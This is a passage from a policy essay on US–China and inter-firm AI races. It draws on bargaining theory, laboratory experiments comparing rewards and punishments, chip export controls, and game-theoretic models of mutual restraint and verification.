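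A rising state can also limit its own advantage. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive for preventive war. In the original example, if the rising side transfers enough technology to raise its rival's later chance of winning from 20 to 40 percent, it can secure peace and keep 260 instead of 240. In the Armstrong race model, giving a rival chips had the drawback of shortening the leader's safety margin. Here a shorter lead makes the leader's promises believable, so a country may have to choose between time for safety work and credibility.

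Power-sharing could prevent the shift by putting the most advanced systems under joint control before either side can use them alone. But neither partner must be able to remove the other later, which is hard to ensure. Shares in an American AI company, for example, would protect Beijing only as far as American courts and officials allowed.

A guarantee that is hard to reverse can secure what a promise can't. In the original example, the declining side would accept peace if it received something worth 70 in advance, on top of the first period's prize. The rising side would still gain, ending up with 260. The guarantee could be money or technology handed over before the shift, or assets that a third party would release if the leader broke its word. Technical limits built into AI chips might serve the same purpose if neither government could remove them.

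Terms fixed at the start may become less suitable as power shifts. Powell (1996) finds that the probability of war depends on the gap between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power. A permanent equal split could therefore become riskier if one country got far ahead. Renegotiation would narrow the gap, but mainly by taking benefits from the weaker side, which is the outcome that side originally feared.

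### Evidence about the size of the shift

How much these guarantees need to cover depends on how long a lead in AI lasts and what a country can do with it. If followers keep matching the best systems within months, even once AI does much of the research, a leader will have little time to exploit its position. If the lead instead grows as AI improves itself, the sceptics are more likely to be right.

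Military tests could show whether better AI makes a real difference to nuclear security. Exercises could measure how reliably it finds submarines, tells missiles from decoys or gets into isolated command networks, and whether the defender can restore its position more cheaply than the attacker can improve. The time between a new design and a working weapon matters too, since manufacturing and training may take long enough for a rival to respond. As Fearon warns, no exercise can reproduce a complete disarming strike, so these tests could rule out some claims of dominance more easily than confirm one.

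If China or Russia started dispersing warheads or building new delivery systems in response to American AI, that would suggest they expected a large shift in power, whether or not the technology could produce one. They would then see little value in a promise of future benefits unless they also got something they could keep.

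## Whether inducements reduce opposition more than coercion

A government that could offer its rival a lasting benefit could also punish it, and needs some idea of which would lead to less opposition. Researchers can't compare the two in experiments on governments, but psychologists and economists have done so many times with volunteers playing for small sums, and political scientists have studied the history of sanctions.

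### Rewards and fines in the laboratory

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) pooled 187 results from 76 papers on social dilemmas (the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, many with more than two players). Each result compares players who faced rewards or punishments with players who faced neither. The table gives the average increase in cooperation, in standard deviations.

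| | Punishment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Games played once | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Games played repeatedly | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Incentive is free to the giver | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Incentive costs the giver something | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Punishment looks slightly more effective overall, but the difference isn't statistically significant, and only 33 of the results concern rewards. In repeated games, which are closer to the competition over AI, the two are almost equally effective. Whether an incentive costs the giver anything seems to matter more than whether it is a reward or a punishment. Balliet and colleagues think that people judge the motive behind an incentive, and that someone who pays to reward or punish others appears to care about the group. If governments reason in the same way, a concession that requires no sacrifice from Washington will win little goodwill in Beijing.

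An incentive that plainly serves the giver can backfire. In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) gave an investor and a trustee 10 units of money each. The investor chose how much to send the trustee and named the return it wanted. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to send back. In one version, the investor could announce in advance a fine of 4 units for a trustee who returned less than the requested amount. Each pair played once and anonymously, so a selfish trustee would never return more than the 4 units needed to avoid the fine.

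| | No fine possible | Fine threatened | Fine available but waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Share of the tripled sum returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Investor's final payoff | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, investors who threatened a fine got back a smaller share than those who had no fine to threaten, and those who could have threatened one but chose not to got back the largest share. This last group had also sent more money. After adjusting for the amount sent, Fehr and Rockenbach still found that the threat lowered the return by about 4.6 units. But investors chose for themselves whether to threaten, so the more trusting ones could have differed in other ways too.

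Threatening a fine reduced the share returned mostly when investors made greedy demands. Returning two-thirds of the tripled sum would leave both players with equal earnings. When investors asked for that much or less, the threat lowered the share returned from 43 to 35 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When they asked for more, the threat lowered it from 60 to 22 percent.

Fehr and Rockenbach then showed these results to the investors in 50 new pairs before they played. Thirty-four of the investors still threatened the fine, about the same proportion as before. Fehr and Rockenbach infer that people want to punish cheats even when it costs them money. Officials who have read the evidence against a sanction might impose it for the same reason.

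The fine was also small. An investor who sent all 10 units could hope for 20 back, but a selfish person would rather pay a fine of 4 than return 20. A large enough fine might have secured the money without any goodwill, so the experiment is a better guide to weak sanctions than to severe ones.

### Using both tools, and hitting back

Governments can usually combine inducements with coercion, but Balliet and colleagues left out experiments that allowed both at once. Two experiments of that kind had different results.

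In the experiment reported in *The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2003), one player proposed how to split $2.40 with another and had to offer at least 40 cents. Depending on the version, the responder could then pay to raise the proposer's earnings, pay to lower them, do either, or do neither. Each cent spent changed the proposer's earnings by 5 cents, so a responder offered only 40 cents could wipe out the $2.00 the proposer had kept. Players made ten decisions and never met the same partner twice. Rewards alone had little effect on how much proposers offered, punishments alone had some, and the two together had a large effect. Andreoni and colleagues concluded that rewards and punishments complement each other.

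In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (2009), Rand, Dreber and colleagues put 192 people into groups of four that stayed together for 50 rounds, so players could get to know their partners. Each round, every player received 20 units and chose how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each unit contributed returned only 0.4 to the contributor, but if everyone gave everything, each would end the round with 32 units instead of 20.

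Contributions declined over time in groups whose members could only contribute, stayed high in groups that could also punish individual members, and rose in groups that could reward them. Giving people both tools did not raise contributions further. Among the 11 groups that had both, those more inclined to reward good contributors contributed more, but those more inclined to punish poor contributors did not. Groups that punished more often also earned less.

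The groups that could reward also earned more than those that could only punish, partly because the game made each reward worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver. As a percentage of the most they could have earned, the groups did about equally well. Unlike a cash payment, an offer of AI technology might also be worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver, if a medical system costs little to copy and is worth a great deal to the country that receives it.

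The answers most likely differ because Rand's players met repeatedly. Withholding a reward that someone expects next round punishes them without starting a fight. Strangers who meet only once have no future reward to lose. The United States and China are much more like Rand's players, at least until one gets so far ahead that it no longer needs the other.

Punishment also works less well when its target can hit back. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which punished players could retaliate. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish. In the 2004 version, Nikiforakis reported that cooperation declined whether or not players kept the same partners. Experiments that rule out retaliation are therefore a poor guide to a contest between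 two powers that can both restrict exports, and they probably overstate how well coercion would work.

The effect of punishment can also depend on the country. In one series of experiments in the pooled data, punishment raised cooperation by 1.36 standard deviations in the United States and 1.23 in China, but had no clear effect in Greece, Saudi Arabia or Oman. Rand and colleagues point out that low contributors in Greece and Oman often punish the people who contribute most. The similar American and Chinese results don't support the idea that only one of the two sides naturally responds to pressure, though the behavior of volunteers is weak evidence of how a Politburo or a cabinet would act.

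Being able to punish can change how people use rewards, and the reverse is also true. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson found that players who could punish offered lower initial wages. Their partners normally repaid trust with cooperation, so cooperation fell. Punishment worked best when it was strong and the punisher had committed to it in advance. In *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, Fuster and Meier found that adding a monetary incentive to contribute led group members to punish free riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher than before. A government that adds export controls to an offer of cooperation should therefore check whether its officials or allies have started to put less effort into the offer.

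### Penalties and voluntary commitments in an AI race

None of these games involves a race, where a reckless player can win outright. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers competing for a large prize. A careful developer spends a small amount on safety and advances one step per round. A careless one spends nothing on safety and advances *s* steps, but with probability *p* a disaster destroys everything it has gained. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they finish together.

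The next table applies their formulas to a case they use often, in which careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. The prize is worth 100 for each round of careful work, and developers also earn a little as they work.

| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Careless alone | Careful alone | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 121.9 | 0.6 | 61.6 |
| 50% | 51 | 76.2 | 0.6 | 38.5 |
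| 90% | 51 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 7.7 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma at 50 percent and a coordination game at 90 percent. At 20 percent, both do better when both are careless, because they get the prize sooner and the risk is tolerable.

Han and colleagues then model a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most. With a large prize, carelessness spreads when *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), but it is better for the developers as a group only when *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. For *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 78 and 33 percent. A penalty is useful only when *p* is between the two thresholds, because only there does the pursuit of individual advantage leave the group worse off.

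Penalizing every careless developer, whatever the risk, can do harm. Penalties that are effective and easy to impose also suppress carelessness in low-risk cases, where the developers would have gained from it. A regulator could avoid this by penalizing only the dangerous races, but early in a technology's development, the regulator may not know which races are dangerous.

Han and colleagues propose an alternative in which any two developers can sign an agreement to be careful, and only a developer that signs and then cheats is penalized. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty for being careless, but its rival will then be careless too.

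If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, two signatories who keep their word each get a payoff of 51. A developer that refuses to sign gets 38.5 against anyone who responds in kind, so signing spreads. If the chance is 20 percent, signatories still get 51, but two refusers each get 61.6, so refusing spreads instead. The regulator doesn't need to estimate the danger, because developers sign when it is high and refuse when it is low.

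In the model, a cheat who faces no penalty could sign the agreement, stay careless and collect a payoff of 76.2. A penalty slows the cheat from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. If imposing it slows the honest partner only from 1 step to 0.7, the partner moves faster than the cheat. If imposing it slows the partner by a full step, the partner stops moving, and some cheats survive in the population. An outside institution that imposes the penalty without slowing the honest partner produces similar benefits.

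This arrangement combines inducement with coercion. A developer joins because it gains a careful rival, and it faces punishment only if it breaks a promise it chose to make. The arrangement therefore differs from the greedy demand in Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment and is closer to the strong, pre-committed punishment that Aquino and colleagues found most effective.

The case for leaving low-risk races alone relies on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the careless developer. At a 20 percent risk, two careless developers together gain about 21 more than two careful ones. If a disaster also did more than 106 in harm to outsiders, slightly more than the whole prize, the expected harm would outweigh that gain. Most of the dangers that worry AI researchers would fall largely on outsiders. Han and colleagues also report that the range of conditions in which developers choose safety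 without any help disappears as the number of competitors grows.

Their scheme suits companies better than states. They suggest enforcing the commitments with legal contracts, which companies can sign if antitrust law allows it. If the United States or China broke a commitment, the other would have to impose the penalty itself, which raises the problem of retaliation again.

### Sanctions and co-optation

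The record of real sanctions is mixed, and scholars disagree about how to interpret it. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues examined 204 episodes in the 2007 edition of their standard history and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five, mostly because he thought military force or something else had produced the result in the others.

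Neither figure shows that inducements would have done better, because governments tend to use coercion in the harder cases. Suppose coercion succeeds in 70 percent of easy disputes and 30 percent of hard ones, while inducements succeed in 60 and 20 percent. If governments use inducements in 40 easy disputes and 10 hard ones, and coercion in 10 easy and 40 hard, inducements will succeed 52 percent of the time and coercion only 38 percent, even though coercion works better in both kinds of dispute.

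Counting only the sanctions that governments imposed adds to the problem, because governments don't need to impose the sanction when a threat works, and the success is easy to miss. The record of inducements also has gaps. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, has argued that governments are reluctant to offer economic inducements to adversaries because they expect future conflict and doubt that the deal will be kept. The inducements on record therefore come disproportionately from relationships that were already fairly good.

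Dictators can also buy off potential opponents or repress them. Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski studied autocrats in the second half of the twentieth century and found that those who gave potential opponents enough of a place in legislatures and parties tended to stay in power longer. In their account, these institutions give outsiders some influence over policy and a stake in the ruler's survival. A legislative seat is also harder to take back quietly than a bribe. This partly addresses the worry that a leader will stop offering inducements once it feels secure.

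The comparison with AI is limited because an autocrat who shares power at home still commands the police, and the people he co-opts usually can't build a rival state. Rulers who expect to last may also find it easier to set up such institutions, so the institutions may contribute less to their survival than it appears. The finding supports giving a rival a continuing role in decisions rather than a single payment, but it comes from rulers who could use repression throughout.

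### What chip controls have changed

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. The strategic case for the controls is that they gain time. Whether they reduce opposition depends on how much China can do and how hard it tries. Suppose controls cut a rival's total AI resources by 30 percent, and the rival had been devoting half of its resources to racing. If it responds by devoting 80 percent of what remains, its racing effort rises by 12 percent. The controls reduce that effort only if the new share stays below about 71 percent.

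The evidence on whether the controls have limited Chinese capability is mixed. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made chip more advanced than the controls were meant to allow, and in early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models. Yet DeepSeek's founder had said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek might have done still better with more chips, as supporters of controls can argue, but the shortage may also have pushed it to use them more efficiently, as opponents can argue.

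Critics of the controls have a stronger argument when they point to China's push for self-sufficiency. In 2025 Washington blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the controls, and then allowed them again a few months later. Chinese officials responded by discouraging companies from buying it, apparently because they didn't want to depend on a supply Washington could cut off at any time. The commitment problem would lead Beijing to treat an inducement from Washington the same way. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the 2022 controls, so they can't have caused all of its effort to achieve it.

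The effect on negotiation is the hardest to judge. The controls diverted the 2024 talks in Switzerland, yet in November 2026 Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI within days of a further tightening. Pressure may work, or at least do no harm, since China kept talking. Alternatively, China may have been willing to talk because Mythos had alarmed both governments, and may have agreed only to things that required very little of it. The second explanation fits the timing better, because the controls were also in force in 2024, when the talks went badly, and the new element in 2026 was the alarm over Mythos. But it doesn't follow that China would have offered more if the controls had been lifted.

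### When inducements work better, and when they fail

Inducements have the best chance when the target can accept the terms without humiliation or serious loss. Trustees in Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment tolerated a threat much better when the request attached to it was fair than when it was greedy. China's leaders might see verified safety measures as a fair request in exchange for access to AI, but they would not see political reform that way.

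The target also has to see the benefits and believe they will continue. In the experiment where rewards did best, Rand's players received them in the same round, from partners they would meet again in the next round. A share in the wealth from superintelligence would arrive years later, from a country that might by then have no reason to pay. The experiment is therefore better evidence about exchanges that begin now, such as medical AI or help defending computer networks, than about promises to share future wealth.

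A rival that wants dominance is much harder to satisfy. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation is worth 3 and defecting alone is worth 5, so an inducement worth 2 is enough to keep a rival from defecting. If the rival values dominance at 9, the inducement has to be worth 6, twice as much as cooperation itself. At some point, it becomes easier to deny the rival the means to dominate than to offer a large enough inducement.

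Payments can also give a rival a reason to start projects that threaten others. Suppose such a project costs 1 to start and another country will pay 3 to stop it. A rival with no interest in the project itself can earn 2 by starting it, and can do the same again next year. An ongoing payment that ends if the rival starts such a project avoids this problem, as long as the payer doesn't raise it each time the rival threatens to start one.

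Threats help most when they protect an exchange that both sides already want. In Han and colleagues' model, cheats exploit honest signatories unless there is a penalty, and Andreoni and colleagues found that rewards were much more effective when punishment was also possible. The threat should be strong enough to deter, aimed at a specific breach, and announced before anyone signs. Fehr and Rockenbach's results suggest that visibly having a sanction and not using it may also have some value, although only 15 of their investors did this in the first experiment.

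Coercion remains the better choice when a rival can't be offered an acceptable alternative, or when it will use anything it receives to attack. It is also attractive when the rival can't easily retaliate. The United States has less of this advantage over China than it once did, because China can restrict supplies of rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

A laboratory study could test this more directly than the experiments above. Teams would race over many rounds, with the leader randomly assigned to offer rewards, threaten sanctions, do both or do neither. Laggards could retaliate, but a large enough lead would end the leader's dependence on them. If rewards stopped working as that point approached, the result would support the sceptics' view of AI promises. Recruiting former officials and company executives as well as students would show whether experience changes the results.

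For governments, the best evidence would come from changes in chip policy unrelated to China's behavior. A license delayed by a court case or a White House dispute is closer to random assignment than one withheld because China has just done something alarming. Some such cases may already exist, since divisions within the Trump administration helped drive the latest curbs. Researchers could compare what followed tightenings and relaxations of this kind, tracking the computing power of China's leading developers, state spending on domestic chips, and Chinese negotiators' concessions on safety. A fall in computing power alone would show that controls weaken China, but spending and concessions would also have to change to show that controls reduce its opposition.

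## When mutual restraint enforces itself

Rewards and penalties need someone to administer them, and AI rivals may have no outside enforcer. Much therefore depends on whether rivals would keep to a safe pace out of self-interest alone. In September 2026, soon after several chief executives called for a slower pace, Fudenberg and Koh studied this question for profit-maximizing companies. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

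### A race past a moving threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any time. Safety is a threshold that advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than a race and doesn't depend on what the firms do. The threshold could represent progress in alignment research or in the readiness of institutions. Both firms are safe while neither is above the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

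Each unit of capability a firm gains raises its profit by α, and each unit its rival gains lowers that profit by β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. If both firms pace, which means keeping level with safety, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, but they keep moving further above the threshold.

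Fudenberg and Koh model danger as a hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. A hazard of 0.9 lasting one unit of time gives a 59 percent chance of disaster. Since the hazard may grow as firms move further above safety, they summarize it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

### Three regions

If the firms all race instead of all pacing, the growth rate of each firm's profits rises by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 in this example. If the effective hazard is lower than this, the extra growth is worth the danger, and firms that start level with safety can't sustain permanent pacing.

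A firm whose rival will race regardless suffers from the rival's progress either way, so racing instead of pacing adds (1 − *g*)α, or 1, to its growth rate. Racing therefore remains a good response to racing until the effective hazard passes 1.

| Effective hazard | Is mutual racing stable? | Is mutual pacing stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

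Both are also stable at exactly 0.5 and exactly 1. The middle region exists only because rivals take business from each other, and its width is (1 − *g*)β.

Pacing requires a danger that is high by everyday standards. Suppose racing together would add 20 percentage points a year to each company's profit growth. Pacing is then possible only if racing carries a hazard of at least 0.2 a year, or about an 18 percent chance of disaster every year. Firms in the model tolerate this much danger because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. A firm that also counted the loss of life, and so considered a disaster ten times as bad as losing those profits, would act as if the hazard were ten times higher, so a danger of about 2 percent a year would be enough.

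### Why one firm may not slow down alone

In the middle region both firms prefer mutual pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, in which the leader is level with safety and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to a safe pace, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for only a short period of safety. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start.

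If the rival instead slows down too once it has caught up, the formula gives the leader 0.370. The leader therefore gains more if the rival follows than it loses if the rival doesn't, and should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will follow.

A bigger lead makes the leader less willing to wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the same formula implies that a leader more than 0.29 ahead, earning about 2.4 times its rival's profit, would rather race forever than let the rival catch up. At a hazard of 0.6, a leader earning just 14 percent more than its rival would make the same choice. In the Armstrong race model, by contrast, a longer lead let the leader be more careful.

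An agreement could avoid this problem by having both firms pace while keeping the gap between them constant, so that the follower stays behind. Each firm would earn about 0.4 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.34 in a permanent race. But the follower would have to accept second place permanently, and a rival that cares about status or fears domination may refuse.

### The threat of a future race

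As in the repeated dilemma described earlier, firms can threaten to abandon restraint forever after a single breach. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can support permanent pacing only if both firms value pacing at least as much as a permanent race. The lower cutoff therefore stays at 0.5, because the threat can't make pacing worthwhile when the danger is too low.

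Firms can also pace without such an unforgiving threat. If one gets ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader waits, and then both pace again. This repairs only small breaches. Two equally capable firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if safety research can catch up soon enough. At a constant hazard of 0.9, they will wait at most 0.12 units of time, and at a hazard of 0.6, at most 0.04. If AI companies are already well past what safety research can support, they may keep racing even though they would have paced from a safer starting point.

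Cooperation between firms can also be dangerous. For sufficiently patient firms in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the two take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both expect to earn more than they would by pacing, but they repeatedly expose themselves and everyone else to disaster. So a stable agreement between firms could still need outside scrutiny.

### What favors restraint

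Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a firm gives up less growth by keeping to a safe pace, and the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.6 would then rule out universal racing. The effect is weaker when danger grows steadily with a firm's distance past the safety threshold, because fast safety progress also keeps racing firms close to that threshold, where they face little danger. Racing can therefore stay stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

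Patience helps sustain mutual restraint if the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later. In the example with the slowed-down leader, the hazard rises with distance from safety. If the discount rate falls from 3 to 1.5, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to 1.26, and only pacing remains stable. If the hazard is constant, patience has no effect on the cutoffs.

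Greater danger also favors pacing, so a safety measure that makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous, without moving the threshold, can lead to more racing. If the constant hazard falls from 0.6 to 0.4, pacing is no longer stable. Firms that faced no danger while pacing would then race and face a 33 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a similar effect in a preliminary model of two states. Each state's knowledge advances by chance through three levels. In every period a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the top level can deploy safely.

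In one of the paper's examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, both states always deploy it. Above about 20 percent, they can wait until the leader masters the technology or the laggard catches up, and use a safer version if they are level. With the paper's other numbers unchanged, cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent would raise the overall chance of disaster from about 4 to 17 percent. Larger safety improvements reduce the overall risk again, so the example is a reason to watch how rivals respond to safer technology rather than to avoid making it safer.

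### When the laggard is the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced system creates danger, so a laggard can race harmlessly. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard can cause a disaster with a weaker system that it doesn't understand well. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard holds back, and the overall risk rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners for a chance to win, and the risk falls if it catches up. A leader that slows down therefore can't assume its rival will close the gap safely.

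*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* supports the concern about laggards with evidence from human players. In that game, two players who are always careless can each expect a total of 68 before accounting for the risk of failure, compared with 59 each for two who are always careful. Mutual carelessness gives a higher expected total only if the final chance of losing everything is below about 13 percent. But a careless player risks only their own winnings, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that would also ruin their rival. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play the same game with more than two companies, and a careless company again risks only its own winnings.

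*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain between unequal rivals that needs no enforcer. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. Paying the laggard in cash installments would run into the commitment problem, and a laggard paid all at once could keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share.

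When being first is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small, because a distant laggard can't force the leader to deal and a very close one may prefer to keep racing. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring, and they see a precedent in the exchange of civilian nuclear technology for restraint on weapons. Their model is still preliminary.

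### Hidden progress

Companies usually see only what their rivals release. Fudenberg and Koh therefore study a version in which a new system stays hidden for a lag *L* and brings no profit or danger during that time. A firm can race in secret for *L* units of time before its rival responds, and it keeps the resulting lead of (1 − *g*)*L* for as long as the race lasts.

For the values used above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard *h*, their formula says that secretly racing is worth

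(1 − *x*)/(1.5 + *h*) + *x*/(2 + *h*), where *x* = e^(−(1.5 + *h*)*L*).

Pacing is worth 0.4, so it remains stable as long as secretly racing is worth no more. The paper doesn't give numerical limits for the lag, so the ones below are calculated from its formula.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at a discount rate of 3 | Longest lag at a discount rate of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
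| 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.41 |

The limit falls quickly as the danger falls. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, cheating is profitable only if the hidden lead raises the cheat's later profits by at least about 36 percent. At a hazard of 0.6, a lead worth 4 or 5 percent is enough. Patience helps even though the hazard is constant, because a patient firm gives more weight to the long race that follows detection. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff of 1, pacing survives any lag.

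The model's unit of time can be any length. If it is ten years, hazards of 0.9 and 0.6 mean about a 9 and a 6 percent chance of disaster a year, and the two limits at a discount rate of 3 are about six years and about ten and a half months. If it is one year, everything happens ten times as fast, and the limits shrink to about seven months and about one month. A faster-moving industry therefore needs faster detection. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could provide it.

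The assumption that hidden systems do nothing until release is questionable. A company could use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, which would make cheating more attractive. If the system could also cause a disaster inside the company, cheating would be less attractive, but anyone who failed to detect the cheating could be in danger without knowing.

### Stopping for good

Faster detection always helps in that model because a firm that slows down can speed up again. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, perhaps because it has lost its research teams. If each firm immediately sees the other stop and both know they are rational, they always stop at a limited level of technology. A firm that stops at that level knows its rival will see this and stop too.

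If each firm learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, racing forever becomes stable and disaster is eventually certain. With fast enough detection, every equilibrium ends the race, but each firm would still like the other to stop first. While they wait, the technology advances past its previous limit by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts its rival to be rational rather than a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, both immediate stopping and endless racing are stable. At high levels, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

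When firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can make it harder to get them to stop early, because each loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If detection is faster still, this problem goes away because stopping first becomes safer. Companies that want restraint should therefore make pauses easy to reverse and try to start them at the same time.

### More developers, and disagreement about danger

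Having more rivals does not by itself prevent restraint. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for a limit on the technology extends to any number of firms, provided every stop is immediately visible. But the limit can rise as rivals are added. In one of their examples, firms compete for market share while the hazard grows with the technology. With one set of values from their charts, a firm whose rival never started would stop when the hazard reached about 0.43, while two rivals could continue until it reached 0.8. Applying the same formula to five equal firms gives 1.1, because each has more market share to take from the others.

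A third firm could even make pacing easier in the model with a moving threshold. If each rival's progress reduces a firm's profit by as much as before, three firms that all race earn no extra profit, because the losses from two rivals' progress cancel the gain from a firm's own. On this calculation, any positive hazard would make pacing possible, although mutual racing would remain stable up to a hazard of 1.

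*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms increases total speed and makes AGI more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public developer can help in some cases. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms in this model choose only once, so it can't show whether the threat of a future race would restrain them. The model does suggest that having more firms makes the problem harder even before any such threat applies.

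Relying on every rival's restraint also becomes riskier as the number of rivals grows. If a company thinks each of its four rivals is 90 percent likely to hold back, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 66 percent confident that all four will. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) offers conditions for cooperation among any number of developers, with imperfect audits and new entrants. But the conditions don't include the number of developers, and the sketched proof relies on a theorem that assumes perfect monitoring, so the paper can't settle how the number of developers affects cooperation.

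As in the RAND race game, one rival that sees little danger can prevent restraint. Suppose one firm puts the hazard of racing at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.4. With the values used above, the second firm expects a payoff of 0.417 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it races. The first firm then gains nothing by stopping, because its rival sets the level of danger. If the second firm instead puts the hazard at 0.6, both can pace, but only if the detection lag is at most 0.09.

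Unequal profits have a similar effect. A firm with an α of 2.3 instead of 2 will pace only if the hazard is at least 0.65, so at a hazard of 0.6 its greater reward for progress is enough to start a race. An agreement could compensate such a firm, but the payments would have to continue for as long as the firm had an incentive to race.

### What researchers would have to measure

Tan models states racing under a shared danger, starting from the observation that the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Racing is stable in both the low-danger region and the middle one, so this behavior doesn't show that restraint is impossible. To tell which region applies, researchers would have to compare the danger of racing with the profit it adds.

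The profit side is easier to estimate. Companies could track how much revenue they gain when they release a better system and how much they lose when a rival does. But past releases may be a poor guide to systems that could bring dominance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits grow smoothly and nobody wins the race outright. If a secret lead could end the competition, the threat to race later would deter very little.

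Danger is much harder to measure because researchers can't observe repeated disasters. They could study near misses and ask experts how the annual risk would change if companies held back. They would also have to ask whether the people who set each company's pace believe those estimates, and whether those people expect a disaster to hurt every company or mainly the one that caused it.

Measuring safety progress requires a scale that also applies to capabilities. One approach would be to track the time between a system gaining a dangerous ability and developers building safeguards that reliably contain it. This would help show how far the industry is above the threshold and whether the gap is growing.

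Researchers would also have to find out whether safety keeps advancing when companies slow down. The model assumes it does, but some safety work may require access to the most capable systems. If pacing cut the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.25, the hazard needed to sustain pacing would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If companies moved researchers from capabilities to safety and raised that speed to 0.75, the required hazard would fall to 0.25.

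A visible, reversible slowdown by a leading company would provide more direct evidence. If close rivals could easily keep racing but slowed down too, that would suggest they saw enough danger to make restraint worthwhile. If they sped up, they might see too little danger, or they might expect the leader to resume. Asking them in advance what they would do if everyone slowed down could help separate these explanations, as long as their later actions matched their answers.

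## Whether rivals can check each other's restraint

A slowdown reassures a rival only if the rival can verify it. A government that has paused may look the same from outside as one that announced a pause but kept working in a guarded data center. In a coordination game, doubt about whether the other side has paused can be enough to start a race.

Good monitoring could even make up for a lack of aligned objectives. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if each side would detect cheating immediately and respond, neither would have to trust the other. It wouldn't matter whether one of them secretly wanted to dominate.

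### What would have to be visible

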